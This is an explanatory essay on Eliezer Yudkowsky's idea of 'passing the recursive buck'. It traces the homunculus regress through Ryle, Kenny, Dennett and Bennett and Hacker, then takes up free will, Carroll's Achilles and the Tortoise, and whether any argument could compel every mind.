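# "Passing the Recursive Buck": Yudkowsky on explaining one black box with another

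## The homunculus regress and inner agents that do explain

"Passing the recursive buck" is the mistake of explaining something one doesn't understand by a second thing that is just as unexplained and raises the same question. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, coined the phrase in a post about free will on the blog Overcoming Bias on 16 June 2008. *[SEQ RERUN] Passing the Recursive Buck*, a later discussion thread on the website LessWrong, summarizes the post as advice to ask what is inside the black box and to expect trouble if the answer is another black box. Philosophers of mind had long argued over a special case of the mistake, in which the second black box is a little person inside the head.

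A black box is something whose effects people know but whose inner workings they do not understand. A driver who knows that the pedal slows the car but knows nothing about hydraulics treats the brakes as a black box. This is harmless until the driver uses the brakes to explain how cars stop.

A homunculus (Latin for "little man") is an inner agent that someone brings in to explain an ability and that already has the ability. LessWrong's *Homunculus Fallacy* gives vision as the classic example. Light enters the eye and forms an image on the retina, the optic nerve carries signals to the visual cortex, and the visual cortex passes them to the rest of the brain, which then "sees" what is there. This is decent physiology except for the last step, which relies on a viewer that can already see. Few people say they believe in a homunculus when asked, but according to Lancaster University's glossary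 entry *Homunculus problem*, popular books of the 1920s and 1930s, including children's dictionaries, commonly explained the brain this way, and some drew it as a set of offices.

The argument against the little man is the homunculus regress. Set out for vision, it has five steps:

1. People can see, and this ability needs an explanation.
2. The explanation on offer is that an inner agent looks at an image in the brain.
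3. Looking at an image is a way of seeing, so the inner agent can see.
4. The inner agent's ability needs an explanation for the same reason that the person's did.
5. By the same theory, that explanation is a second agent inside the first, looking at a second image, and so on without end.

Someone defending the homunculus will probably want to reject step 4 and say that the homunculus just sees, with no further image or viewer. But if something can see without a viewer inside it, then seeing does not require an inner viewer, and there is no longer a reason to put one in the person's head.

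The homunculus regress fails to explain how a viewer gets from an image to seeing something. Its infinite length isn't quite the problem, since every whole number has a larger one after it and this does arithmetic no harm. Even if there were an endless row of viewers, each inside the last, a complete description of the row would list who looks at what without saying how any of them sees. That explanation was already missing with the first homunculus, and the endless series only makes the gap hard to overlook. Lancaster University identifies the same flaw, which is that the little man repeats the original problem.

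For the same reason, the regress does not prove that there is no homunculus. If surgeons opened a skull and found a tiny man watching a screen, the homunculus theory would be true, but vision would be as puzzling as before.

### Ryle's planners and Kenny's fallacy

The regress can arise from inner acts as well as inner agents. In *The Concept of Mind*, the Oxford philosopher Ryle (1949) used it against what he called the "intellectualist legend", the view that an act is intelligent only if an earlier inner act of considering a rule or plan steered it. On this view, a chef recites the recipe inwardly before cooking, and a chess player runs over the rules and tactical maxims before making a good move.

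But considering a rule is itself something people do well or badly. Ryle imagines a hero about to swim out to a drowning man, and asks why the hero thinks of the right maxim, out of thousands, rather than a cooking recipe or a rule of formal logic. Picking the relevant maxim takes intelligence, so according to the legend, an earlier act of reflecting on how to reflect must have guided the choice, and that act needs another before it. Applying a maxim also takes good sense, because maxims are general and situations are particular. A soldier does not become a shrewd general by agreeing with Clausewitz. Ryle observes that if people had to plan their thoughts before thinking them, they would never begin, since "this planning would itself be unplanned".

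Ryle accepts that people often plan first, and that planning often helps. The regress refutes only the claim that all intelligence in action comes from a prior intelligent act. Ryle also concluded that intelligence lies in how an act is performed, and that hidden inner operations are the wrong place to look for it. The regress does not establish this broader conclusion, because it does not apply to theories in which the inner operations are not themselves intelligent. This limit is important because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gilbert Ryle* points out, the idea that intelligence rests on hidden computations became one of the foundations of cognitive science.

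The philosopher Anthony Kenny gave the mistake its usual name in his 1971 paper "The Homunculus Fallacy", though he objected more to the misuse of words than to an infinite regress. The paper starts from Wittgenstein's remark that we can say only of a human being, and of what behaves like one, that it sees or is blind, hears or is deaf. Psychologists, physiologists and computer experts often say such things of brains and circuits, and defend the habit as a harmless teaching aid. Kenny thought it dangerous because someone who writes that the brain sees the retinal image may well feel they have explained something, when they have only applied a verb for what a person does to an organ.

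### Inner agents that do less than the whole

The main reply to the regress is that the five steps are correct but don't apply to every inner agent. The psychologist Fred Attneave argued in his 1961 paper "In Defense of Homunculi" that the series is endless only if the little man has to do everything the person does. If he does only part of the work, a smaller question remains.

Fodor (1968), in *The Appeal to Tacit Knowledge in Psychological Explanation*, imagined a little man who ties shoes by following a set of instructions. Fodor insisted that the instructions provide the explanation. The man only stands in "pro tem" for whatever faculties apply them, which no psychologist of the time could specify. Stich and Nichols call Fodor's paper perhaps the earliest philosophical account of explaining behaviour by knowledge that the agent uses without being aware of it.

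Fodor also limited what the instructions cover. The little man's library holds a pamphlet on speaking Latin, but none on speaking Latin fluently or on being intelligent. Fodor reasoned that if speaking Latin well needed its own pamphlet, following that pamphlet well would need another, and "Ryle's regress" would begin. Speaking Latin well is the same activity as speaking Latin, done better. This removes one source of the regress, but it doesn't explain how the little man can read the pamphlets, which itself takes considerable ability.

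In *Brainstorms*, a collection of essays first published in 1978, Dennett (1981) describes how a theory can explain the intelligence it assumes. He begins with a version of the regress that seems to make psychology impossible. Psychology has to assume inner representations, such as images or beliefs, but something is a representation only for someone who understands it. That someone is a homunculus, with beliefs and goals of its own, so psychology needs homunculi, and they lead to a regress. Dennett calls this Hume's Problem, after David Hume, who tried to do without an inner manager by having ideas trigger one another through association. Dennett thinks this didn't work and couldn't have.

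The way out of the regress came from how AI programmers worked in the 1960s and 1970s. A programmer who wants a computer to understand questions in English splits the job into smaller ones, such as recognising that a sentence is a question and telling its subject from its predicate. Each smaller job gets a box on a flow chart, which amounts to an order to put a little man there to do it. Dennett calls any such inner agent a "homunculus", whether or not it has the whole ability. The programmer then breaks each box down into another flow chart, with more and stupider little men. The ones at the bottom need only pick the larger of two numbers, or remember whether to say yes or no, so a machine can replace them. Dennett calls this discharging a homunculus. He considers the little men a problem only when they "duplicate entire the talents they are rung in to explain".

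The same approach removes the difficulty with representations that gives rise to Hume's Problem. The rawer a representation is, the more intelligent its user has to be. Using only the pattern of light and dark on the retina would take a very intelligent reader, but if earlier stages have already marked the edges and grouped them into shapes, a much less intelligent one will do. The understanding that seemed to need one inner reader is spread over many stages, each of which has only a little.

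Dennett's test for whether any unexplained intelligence remains in a box is whether the program runs, since a computer will not supply a missing step. A working program proves that a machine can have the ability in question, but not that brains produce it in the same way, and Dennett warns against that inference. Not everyone accepts the scheme. Nizami, in *Reductionism ad absurdum*, traces it back to Attneave's paper and holds that Attneave was wrong.

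### Can a part of a brain see a little?

The neuroscientist Maxwell Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker developed Kenny's complaint into an objection that, if it holds, rules out Dennett's method from the start. Dennett explains an ability by positing little men who have less and less of it, but Bennett and Hacker (2006), in *Reply to Professor Dennett and Professor Searle*, deny that a part of a brain can have any of it. They call it the mereological fallacy, after mereology, the study of parts and wholes, to credit a part with something that only a whole can intelligibly have. For example, a clock keeps time and an aeroplane flies, but the clock's fusée (one of the parts of its drive) and the aeroplane's engines do not. Likewise, people say that an animal sees because of how it behaves, such as when it moves closer for a better view or peers through the bushes, and its cortex does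 neither. Bennett and Hacker therefore hold that the claim that a brain region sees is senseless rather than false.

Dennett (2007) had answered this in *Philosophy as Naive Anthropology*, the paper that Bennett and Hacker were replying to. He agreed that no part of a brain has a full-blown belief, but argued that a part can have a weaker kind. A small child can "sort of believe" that her father is a doctor while having only a hazy idea of what doctors are. In the same way, a region of the brain can sort of believe that a door just ahead is open. Dennett takes it as an empirical fact that parts of brains do things strikingly like guessing and deciding. He thinks the likeness is close enough to justify stretching the ordinary words, and adds that scientists who stretch them get testable hypotheses.

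Bennett and Hacker object that the child meets some of the usual standards for believing, since she can point to her father's office when someone asks where the doctor is, while a piece of cortex meets none. They add that by Dennett's standard of likeness, a brain is also sort of an ocean, because it is grey and wrinkled and has currents running through it.

The jibe is fair against loose uses of the stretched vocabulary, which are common. Saying that the hippocampus "sort of remembers" explains nothing about memory. But the objection is weaker against the method of explaining a whole by its parts. An aeroplane's engines and wings cannot fly by themselves, yet engineers explain its flight by thrust, lift and the way the parts fit together. This kind of explanation requires parts that lack the ability being explained. Even as a point about words, the objection is open to doubt. *The Nonsense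 View*, a book chapter on the dispute, argues that it fails by Bennett and Hacker's own standards and reports that neuroscientists who know of the objection do not endorse it.

### Nine detectors and a count

A hypothetical device illustrates an explanation of this kind that leaves nothing unexplained. Nine light detectors are arranged in a three-by-three grid. Each sends a 1 if light falls on it and a 0 if not. Below each column, a counter adds up that column's three signals. A final unit receives the three totals and outputs "vertical bar" if any of them is three.

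| Where the light falls | Left total | Middle total | Right total | Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle column | 0 | 3 | 0 | Vertical bar |
| Top row | 1 | 1 | 1 | Nothing |
| One diagonal | 1 | 1 | 1 | Nothing |
| Whole grid | 3 | 3 | 3 | Vertical bar |

The first three patterns light the same number of detectors, so only the wiring separates an upright line from a flat one. No part of the device sees a bar. Each detector responds to one square, each counter to three, and the last unit receives only numbers. Someone who sides with Bennett and Hacker can accept the whole description, because it never uses a word like "see" or "decide".

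The description also lets us predict mistakes. If the central detector is disconnected, the device will miss a bar in the middle column but still detect one in either of the other two. "A little man watches the grid" gives us no way to predict this. The last row of the table shows how little has been explained. The nine detectors can be on or off in 512 combinations. The device reports a bar for the 169 that fill at least one column, although only three of these are a bar on a dark background. The parts explain how the device detects a full column, which is some way short of recognising a bar and even further from seeing one.

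### Two conditions for a sound explanation

Recursive programs, which call themselves, illustrate the difference between a harmless inner agent and a useless one. The factorial of a number is the product of all the whole numbers from 1 up to it. A program can compute the factorial of 3 by calling itself to compute the factorial of 2, then multiplying the result by 3. The factorial of 2 requires the factorial of 1, which requires the factorial of 0. The calls stop there because the programmer has specified that the factorial of 0 is 1. This is called the base case. The program then uses it to compute the factorials of 1, 2 and 3, which are 1, 2 and 6.

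Suppose the program is changed so that it computes the factorial of 3 by calling itself on 3. It never returns an answer, because it calls itself on the same case. A program can call itself without this problem if the case changes. The little man who watches the image has the same problem as the changed program, since he is given the question that the person could not answer.

A smaller case is not enough either. If only the line about 0 were deleted from the original program, it would call itself on 2, 1, 0, minus 1, minus 2 and so on, and never return. A series of homunculi could also continue forever, each a little less able than the last and none of them a mechanism. So a sound explanation by inner agents has to meet two conditions. Each agent must have less of the ability than the whole it helps to explain, with an account of how the agents' work combines (the multiplying, in the factorial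 program). And after a finite number of steps, the series must end in parts that work without any of the ability.

In Dennett's strict version of the second condition, the smallest parts of a psychological theory must not perform tasks that require intelligence. He connects this with Church's thesis, the widely accepted but unprovable claim that a simple idealised computer could carry out any step-by-step procedure a person could follow mechanically. If the thesis is true, a machine could run any psychology that leaves no intelligence unexplained in its smallest parts.

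*The fallacy of the homuncular fallacy* (2018) disputes the first condition. It argues that positing the same capacity in a part as in the whole is no fallacy, and that the ever stupider homunculi of modern theories add nothing to those theories. The first claim may be right about what exists, since some part of a brain may have an ability that the whole person has, as the tiny man at the screen would. But citing that part does not explain how the ability comes about, and the first condition concerns only explanation. The second claim is harder to dismiss, and Dennett's own method gives it some support, because once the flow charts reach the bottom, the little men can drop out of the theory, as they did from the grid.

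Research has to establish where the regress ends, and the answer can change. Dennett (2008), in *Competition in the brain*, still held that the passage on stupider and stupider homunculi was basically right, but regretted the words "committee" and "machine". "Committee" suggests an orderly organization whose parts are all supplied whatever they do. Dennett now thought that neurons compete for energy, raw materials and influence, somewhat as free-living cells do. The earlier account had treated neurons as simple parts, and so had stopped "at least one step too early". Both conditions still hold after this correction, because a neuron that competes for supplies still does not see or understand anything.

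Most explanations in psychology still rely on something unexplained, so by the strict standard they are unfinished. But they explain more than the little man who watches the image does. Fodor's shoe-tier is also a black box, but the list of steps he follows explains part of how people tie their shoes. The remaining question is how anything reads and carries out an instruction, which is different from the question of how people tie their shoes.

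## The 2008 post: free will and the second black box

Yudkowsky's post applies the regress to choosing instead of seeing. Someone runs into a burning orphanage, saves a child, and afterwards tries to work out what determined the decision. The rescuer considers empathy, but if a nuclear weapon had been about to go off next door, they would have run to disarm it and let the orphanage burn, so burning orphanages don't simply control them. Fear clearly didn't control them, and they feel they could have ignored duty. Finding no decisive motive, the rescuer concludes that a "you" outside the motives looks them over and picks which ones to follow.

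Most people stop here, saying that they chose of their own free will. That feels like an explanation, and they don't ask how free will made the choice. Yudkowsky asks whether the extra "you" is built to side with the good motives every time or rolls a die. He suspects that the question has no answer, because nobody standing in front of a burning building makes a second decision about which motives to favour. People who insist on an answer are still liable to invent one, and to remember a philosophical debate about morality that never took place. That debate doesn't help them, because the rescuer could have shrugged off any argument in it. None of the arguments was decisive either, so there must be yet another "you" that decides which arguments deserve attention.

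Yudkowsky cites no experiments on false memories of this kind, but his point doesn't depend on them. If the rescuer really had stood there debating ethics, we could still ask why the rescuer accepted one argument over another, and "I chose to listen to it" would be the same kind of answer as before, now applied to the choice of argument.

### Fear 6, empathy 5, duty 3

Some made-up numbers show where the rescuer's reasoning goes wrong. Suppose fear pulls the rescuer away from the fire with a strength of 6, while empathy pulls towards the child with a strength of 5 and duty with 3. The rescuer goes in if the combined pull towards the child is stronger than the pull away. Neither empathy nor duty alone would outweigh fear, but together they come to 8, so the rescuer goes in. The three numbers and the rule for combining them already determine the decision, which leaves nothing for a chooser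 to do.

The nuclear weapon doesn't change this. If the wish to disarm it has a strength of 20, the rescuer runs next door instead. A motive of strength 20 can outweigh one of strength 8, but that doesn't mean the weaker motive had no effect when the opposing one had a strength of 6.

The rule could be called the chooser, since something has to compare the totals, but this is harmless because a machine can compare two numbers without any sense of right and wrong. In *The Ultimate Source*, which appeared the day before, Yudkowsky says that a person's will is all the factors in a decision, together with the way they combine. He compares looking for a will beyond these to examining the fingers, the palm and the thumb one at a time and concluding that the hand must be something else.

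The same mistake would arise with brain cells. Yudkowsky imagines people who can watch their neurons fire one at a time, and perhaps also alter the firing. They would seem to control whichever neuron they looked at, rather than be controlled by it. But they would be wrong to infer that their neurons as a whole don't control them, because the rest of their neurons are doing the looking.

The rescuer reasoned that if no part is decisive, something beyond the parts must be. One case in which the parts jointly settle the matter is enough to show that this doesn't follow, even though real motives may not have fixed strengths and probably don't just add up.

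### Why every motive looks optional

The rescuer's thought "I could have ignored my duty" still needs explaining, because it is convincing and recurs at every level. In *Possibility and Could-ness*, Yudkowsky (2008) traces it to how planning works. A simple planning program starts with the present state, a goal, and a list of actions that turn one state into another. It collects the states it has found a way to reach. If it has a route from San Jose to San Francisco and another from San Francisco to Berkeley, it adds Berkeley to the collection. It stops when the collection includes the goal.

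The program labels a state "reachable" if some chain of actions leads to it. It has to give the actions themselves that label without such a chain, or it would have nowhere to begin. Yudkowsky calls these actions primitively reachable. The program also has to evaluate the options it will reject. It supposes that it takes action A and works out what follows, does the same for action B, and only then compares the results. Until it finishes, nothing in the program marks which action it will take, even if its code and input allow only one outcome.

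Yudkowsky suggests that human brains do something similar, and that the label feels from the inside like "I could do that any time I wanted". This gives "could" a meaning that doesn't conflict with determinism. A man who is not suicidal could jump off a cliff, in the sense that jumping is among the actions he can consider and he would fall if he chose it. It may also be physically impossible that he will jump, because his brain will never make that choice.

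If this is right, the rescuer is correct to think "I could have ignored my duty", but only in the sense that ignoring it was one of the labelled options. The thought doesn't explain what would have done the ignoring. And since the label attaches to any option the rescuer considers, including rejecting a particular argument, the thought will recur at every level of reflection. I think this is the best part of Yudkowsky's case, at least as a diagnosis, because it explains the regress as well as objecting to it. It is still a hypothesis about human psychology that rests on an analogy with simple programs.

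### What counts as passing the buck

Yudkowsky calls passing the recursive buck an "antipattern", a programmer's word for a common response to a problem that makes matters worse. He defines it as explaining one black box by another. This covers more than the homunculus, because the second box doesn't have to be an agent inside a person, or an agent at all. His example is explaining what caused the universe by an endless hierarchy of gods, none of whom created themselves. He meant this as something nobody says, but a reader replied that they knew several Mormons who believed it, although their church doesn't officially emphasize the doctrine.

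Taken literally, the definition is too broad. Mendel explained the proportions of tall and short pea plants by hereditary factors whose nature nobody knew, so he was explaining one black box with another. This was also excellent science, because the factors accounted for the proportions and left a different question, about what the factors were made of. In all of Yudkowsky's examples, the second box raises the same question as the first, but his definition doesn't include this feature.

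A rescuer who says "free will" and asks nothing more has given a mysterious answer, which names the unknown and stops at the first black box. If the rescuer says "I freely chose to let my empathy win", the explanation has moved on to a second box. Yudkowsky thinks this mistake, passing the buck, is rarer because most people never get past the first box. LessWrong's page on the homunculus fallacy classes it as a mysterious answer, which is right for people who put a viewer in the head and leave it there, but anyone who gives that viewer a viewer of its own is passing the buck.

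Yudkowsky also connects the mistake with his earlier fable, *Artificial Addition*. In it, nobody knows how addition works, and experts build calculators by typing in sums one by one for numbers from zero to one hundred. Covering every pair takes 10,201 entries, and the calculator still displays an error for 200 plus 200. The experts are listing the results of a process they could write in a few lines if they understood it. The rescuer's series of choosers is the same kind of list. Every entry comes from one short process, looking at a motive and noticing that one could override it, and adding entries doesn't help anyone understand that process.

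The second box can even be a technical term. In a later post attacking modal logic, the logic of possibility and necessity, Yudkowsky describes how people "bounce" off a hard word such as "could" by defining it as something like "the set of realizable worlds that follow from a starting world under the laws of physics". The definition looks precise, but "realizable" just means "possible". Readers replied that philosophers invented modal logics to study how such notions behave, much as mathematicians study different geometries, and that unpacking words has to stop somewhere. This is a good defence of modal logic, but the definition still doesn't explain "could".

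The same test applies to Yudkowsky's own word "reachable." It passes in a computer program, because the list of actions is only data and the rule for extending the label doesn't depend on any notion of what is possible. For people, it passes only if the brain has some such list, which is a question for psychologists.

### The structure that "simply is the buck"

Yudkowsky introduces his cure with a joke. He writes that stopping the buck takes the pattern "The Recursive Buck Stops Here", applying the pattern takes the buck-stopping trick, the trick takes buck-stopping talent, and the talent comes from practice at stopping bucks. The joke is in the spirit of Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), a book about self-reference in mathematics, art and minds. Yudkowsky lists the book among the works his post follows, and tells readers who can't see where the series of choosers is heading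 that they haven't read it.

Yudkowsky doesn't cite a specific passage. One likely source is the dialogue in which Achilles asks a genie for a wish about wishes. The genie has to get permission from a Meta-Genie, who has to ask a Meta-Meta-Genie, and so on. The book also reprints Lewis Carroll's dialogue between Achilles and the Tortoise, which describes a regress about rules of inference.

Yudkowsky's serious advice is to notice when you have reached for another black box, and then to find "the non-mysterious structure that simply is the buck". As a model, he points to the discussion of adding machines in a post on causality and moral responsibility from three days earlier. Someone who knows how to build an adder from logic gates can build one from Lego, ant trails or rolling ping-pong balls. To add two binary digits, one gate outputs 1 if exactly one of them is 1, which gives the digit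 to write down. Another outputs 1 if both are 1, which gives the carry. A little more wiring passes the carry to the next column.

No single gate can add two long numbers, and the machine has no separate adder besides its gates. Anyone who understands the wiring can see that the machine really adds, even though it is deterministic and somebody designed it to add. A person who hasn't seen the wiring might call the result artificial addition. Yudkowsky treats the rescue the same way. The rescuer's choice was the process of empathy and duty overpowering fear, and no further choice was needed to make that happen.

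Explaining free will is harder than the comparison with addition suggests, because people disagree about what has to happen for someone to choose freely. A critic can accept every detail of the mechanism and still deny that it amounts to free choice. This problem doesn't arise with addition, since everyone agrees on what a machine must do to add and anyone can check its answers.

Vision is a more straightforward case. Yudkowsky says that anyone who knows a little about how the visual cortex reworks signals from the eye can see that no second visual cortex has to look at the first. He admits that this explanation depends on neuroscience. Each black box, he writes, "is its own scientific problem", and there is no safe procedure for looking inside. His advice covers only how to recognise a black box and how to avoid running away from it or settling for a fake explanation. Dennett's method of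 discharging a homunculus is more specific, since the theorist at least knows to look for simpler parts.

Some recursion in thinking is real and shouldn't be treated as buck-passing. In LessWrong comments in 2009, one participant proposed a recursion that always stops at a finite depth but has no limit on how deep it can go. Another answered that programmers use such recursions all the time, but that attempts to do the same in epistemology or logic always turn into an infinite hierarchy. The reply drew on Dennett's *Consciousness Explained*. When people test how many times they can become aware of their own awareness, they never hit a limit, because the series ends whenever they stop looking. Likewise, people can ask whether they are deciding something rationally, and then whether that question was sensible, but they have to stop at some point to decide.

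The proposal describes reflection well. Someone may reflect two levels up before choosing a job, and both levels are real events that can change the outcome. (The Alignment Forum's *Yudkowsky's Law of Ultrafinite Recursion* states that infinite recursions are "at most three levels deep" in practice.) But the proposal can't explain choosing in general. The last level of reflection ends in a judgement that no further reflection produced, so something else has to explain that judgement.

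### An author who writes himself

The extra chooser appeals to people partly because they want to be more than a link in a chain of causes. *The Ultimate Source* addresses this wish. Some philosophers hold that a decision is free only if the person is its ultimate source, meaning that nothing earlier determined it. On this view, if the rescuer went in only because their parents had taught them to help others, the parents seem to have made the decision.

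Yudkowsky's main reply is that an event has many causes, none of which is the single true one. A large enough asteroid could have prevented Kennedy's assassination by hitting Lee Harvey Oswald at the right moment. The rescuer's parents helped to produce the person who stood in front of the orphanage, but it was the rescuer who weighed up the fire and the child.

He then asks what being an ultimate source would take. As an author, Yudkowsky can make Brennan, a character in his stories, step off a cliff, and he can also decide how brave Brennan is and everything that ever happened to him. Even having this much power over oneself wouldn't be enough. Yudkowsky had Brennan join a secret society because he wanted to write about that society, and he hadn't chosen to want this. An ultimate source would have to write its own life from the beginning without that life having influenced the writing.

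A time machine wouldn't help. Suppose Jane travels back, builds herself out of raw atoms and oversees her own childhood. She already has a character when she does this, and it came from the childhood she is about to arrange. She also didn't determine why this loop exists rather than one in which she turns out differently. The same difficulty applies to a single decision, since a person makes it with beliefs and feelings they already have. Yudkowsky half-remembered the argument from a philosophy paper he could no longer find. A commenter under *The Ultimate Source* thought the paper might be their own unpublished draft, which contrasted actual control with "novelist control".

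The philosopher Galen Strawson uses a very similar regress to reach a bleaker conclusion. He argues that people act as they do because of the way they are, so to be ultimately responsible for an action, they would have to be responsible for the way they are. They would then need to have chosen their own character on the basis of earlier preferences, and to be responsible for those preferences too. Nobody can complete the series, so nobody is ultimately responsible for anything. Strawson thinks this holds whether or not determinism is true, since people wouldn't be responsible for random events in their past either.

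Yudkowsky and Strawson both conclude from the regress that there are no ultimate sources, but Yudkowsky, unlike Strawson, thinks responsibility doesn't need one. He writes that if an alien had created Lenin knowing what Lenin would do, Lenin would still be a jerk, and the alien would be a bigger one. He also proposes asking when people feel free. They do when they believe that nothing would stop them from taking any of several actions, and they are still judging the consequences and don't know which they will take. Unlike a jail cell, determinism can't remove this condition.

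A commenter under *Possibility and Could-ness* pointed out that this is close to classical compatibilism, the view that freedom and determinism are consistent. The commenter with the unpublished draft objected that nobody had doubted that people have this modest kind of control. The objection is serious if the dispute is about what people deserve. Yudkowsky's account explains why choices feel free, but that explanation will not change the mind of someone who thinks wrongdoers deserve to suffer only if they made themselves what they are. Strawson could accept nearly all of the account.

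### An agent who just chooses

Other philosophers accept that the chain has to end and say it ends with the person. According to agent-causal theories, the cause of a free decision is the agent and not some earlier event in the agent's brain. Roderick Chisholm said in a 1964 lecture that each of us, when we act, is "a prime mover unmoved". Timothy O'Connor, who has defended a more recent version, argues that nothing could be a sufficient cause of an agent's causing a decision. If the agent is a basic cause, nothing else made the agent choose, so the regress never starts.

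Chisholm's position is better than saying the homunculus "just sees", because his agent is the whole person, while the homunculus is only a part. So it is wrong to accuse Chisholm of hiding a second chooser behind the first.

Agent causation is a mysterious answer to "How did I choose empathy over fear?", though it could still be true as a claim about what kinds of causes exist. Critics ask what it adds to a decision to say that the agent caused it. Chisholm replied that we can just as well ask what it adds to say that one event caused another instead of merely coming before it. Every theory has to take something as basic, and that is not a fault. But physicists can use a basic law to predict what will happen, whereas "the agent caused it" would have fitted running away as well as it fits the rescue. To explain why the rescuer went in, an agent-causal theorist has to bring in reasons such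 as the child's danger, as O'Connor does, and those reasons then provide whatever explanation there is.

The same goes for the extra chooser in Yudkowsky's post. Suppose a chooser considers the weights of 6, 5 and 3 and always picks the side with the larger total. The rescuer then behaves exactly as they would without it, so nobody could tell from their decisions whether it was there. If the chooser sometimes picks the side with the smaller total, anyone who could measure the motives separately would find decisions that the motives don't explain. Yudkowsky's argument removes the usual reason for believing in a chooser, because people would find that no single motive was decisive whether or not they had one, but it doesn't rule out either kind. Decisions that went against the weights would be a new reason to believe in one, and whoever found them would then have to explain why the chooser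 picked the weaker side when it did.

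## Rules of inference and moral arguments

The rescuer at the orphanage could have shrugged off any argument, which raises the question of what makes anyone accept one. Yudkowsky took this up two weeks later with the help of Lewis Carroll, who taught mathematics at Oxford as well as writing the Alice books. In Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895), the Tortoise has Achilles write down three sentences based on Euclid:

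- **A:** Things equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- **B:** Two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- **Z:** Those two sides are equal to each other.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but not Z, and challenges Achilles to use logic to force it to accept Z. Achilles asks it to accept C, which is "If A and B are true, Z must be true". The Tortoise accepts C once Achilles has written it in his notebook, but still doesn't accept Z. Achilles protests that Z follows from A, B and C. That is a further claim, so he writes it down as D: "If A and B and C are true, Z must be true". Achilles then says that logic will force the Tortoise to accept Z, and the Tortoise has him write that down too, as E. Months later the notebook is nearly full, and the Tortoise counts a thousand and one steps so far, with several million to go.

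None of the additions helps, because A and B were already enough. C is true only because Z follows from A and B, so it can't make the argument any stronger. The Tortoise fails to move from the sentences it accepts to the conclusion. C turns that move into another sentence, so the Tortoise then has to get to Z from three sentences instead of two, and D makes it four. Each addition makes the task larger, whereas each call in the factorial program gets closer to a base case.

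According to Abeles and Moktefi (2017), nobody replied to the dialogue in Carroll's lifetime, though it is now a classic of the philosophy of logic. *Dummett, Achilles and the tortoise* (Engel, 2005) gives the usual lesson that a rule of inference isn't another premise. Ryle thought that knowing such a rule is knowing how to do something, and that no sentence like C can express it. His example is a chef who cooks well without reciting a recipe.

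### A mind already in motion

In *Created Already in Motion*, Yudkowsky calls Achilles' mistake passing the recursive buck. Achilles tries to get the Tortoise to infer Z by giving it another sentence, but the Tortoise would have to draw an inference from that sentence too. Yudkowsky's remedy is "The Buck Stops Immediately". Whenever the Tortoise believes X and "if X then Y", its mind has to add Y to its beliefs. The mind has to carry out this rule, called modus ponens, whether or not it also has a belief about the rule.

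Yudkowsky uses the word "dynamic" for something a physical mind does over time, whereas a belief is data that the mind stores and manipulates. A rock has no dynamics, so giving it more premises could not make it reach a conclusion. A written description of a dynamic isn't itself a dynamic, because the text doesn't carry out the process it describes. This is why Yudkowsky writes that a mind must be "created already in motion".

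Suppose a text file contains "It is raining" and "If it is raining, the street is wet". Adding "If both of these are true, the street is wet" only makes the file longer. But a short program that looks for pairs of the form X and "if X then Y", and writes down Y, would add "The street is wet" without the third sentence. The program is also just text until a processor runs it. The processor's circuits are wired so that one pattern of voltages produces the next, so it needs no further text on how to run programs. This explains how machines, at least, can carry out an instruction, a question that Fodor's shoe-tier left open.

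When applied to people, the word "dynamic" stands for a process in the brain that someone still has to describe. "Achilles infers Z because he has the dynamic of inferring" would be a mysterious answer. But Yudkowsky's argument does give us reason to look for a mechanism rather than another belief.

### Fuzzle, lettuce and souvlaki

Yudkowsky extends the argument to morality with an invented word, "fuzzle". In his example, a mind believes that if a toddler is on the train tracks, then pulling the toddler off is fuzzle, and it believes that a toddler is on the tracks. If it carries out modus ponens, it will conclude that pulling the toddler off is fuzzle, but it won't act on that conclusion unless it has another dynamic that sends whatever it believes to be fuzzle to the system that controls its actions.

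Another belief can't replace the missing dynamic. Suppose the mind comes to believe that whenever something is fuzzle, sending it to the action system is fuzzle too. It can infer that sending "pull the toddler off" to the action system is fuzzle, then that sending this new action there is fuzzle, and so on, but it never pulls the toddler off the train tracks. Nor does it help to prove to the mind that minds with the dynamic are more fuzzle than minds without it. The proof would change only a mind that already replaces its own code with any code it believes to be more fuzzle.

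The philosopher Simon Blackburn made a similar argument in "Practical Tortoise Raising", a 1995 paper for the centenary of Carroll's dialogue. As Engel reports it, someone can prefer lettuce to souvlaki, know that the moment to choose has come, and still fail to choose the lettuce, however many premises we add about how right or rational that preference is. Blackburn concludes that deliberation can end in a decision only with a "brute extra" that facts and reason don't control. This is close to Hume's view that reason alone never moves anyone to act.

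No premise can replace Yudkowsky's dynamic either, but that doesn't mean facts and reason have no control over it. A gambler who takes a statistics course may stop inferring that a number is due when it hasn't come up for a while. The course changed one of the gambler's dynamics through others the gambler already had. Blackburn could fairly reply that those others were a brute extra too, though a later argument might change them in turn.

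Some philosophers draw a similar conclusion about logic. They hold that we can escape Carroll's regress only if knowing modus ponens is an attitude in favour of drawing certain conclusions rather than a cognitive state. In *Logical Expressivism and Carroll's Regress*, Besson (2019) argues that this doesn't follow.

### Arguments that would move any mind

A few days earlier, in *No Universally Compelling Arguments*, Yudkowsky had concluded more generally that compulsion is a property of minds that process arguments, not of the arguments. Suppose a mind accepts an argument, and one of its transistors registers this by putting out +3 volts. Engineers could build a very similar mind with a little gray man behind a trapdoor under the transistor. At the crucial moment he climbs out and sets the output to −3 volts, so this mind doesn't accept the argument. For an argument to persuade every possible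 mind, a little blue woman whom nobody had built in would have to appear from nowhere and strangle him. (The gray man isn't a homunculus of the kind that starts a regress, since a timer could do his job.)

Yudkowsky applies this point in his posts on metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and what could make them true. People sometimes expect moral truths, if there are any, to come with arguments that would convince absolutely anyone. If no argument in any subject can do that, then moral arguments have no special defect in failing to do it.

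Many readers took the claim to be about ethics alone. In a later discussion on LessWrong, one of them was astonished that it also covered mathematics and science, since "of course" those had universally compelling arguments. Others pointed to possible minds that don't use modus ponens, or that can't learn from any amount of evidence because of the assumptions they start with.

One participant suggested that the two sides meant different things by "universally". No argument will persuade every possible mind, but any sufficiently sane and intelligent mind might eventually accept relativity and quantum mechanics. By contrast, no argument would get a sane and intelligent machine that wants only paperclips to value life or beauty. Another participant suspected a trick, since sane minds would accept the arguments by definition if "sane" means using modus ponens and learning from experience. A third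 replied that sanity could mean a tendency to reach true conclusions from many kinds of evidence, in which case sane minds would use modus ponens because it works.

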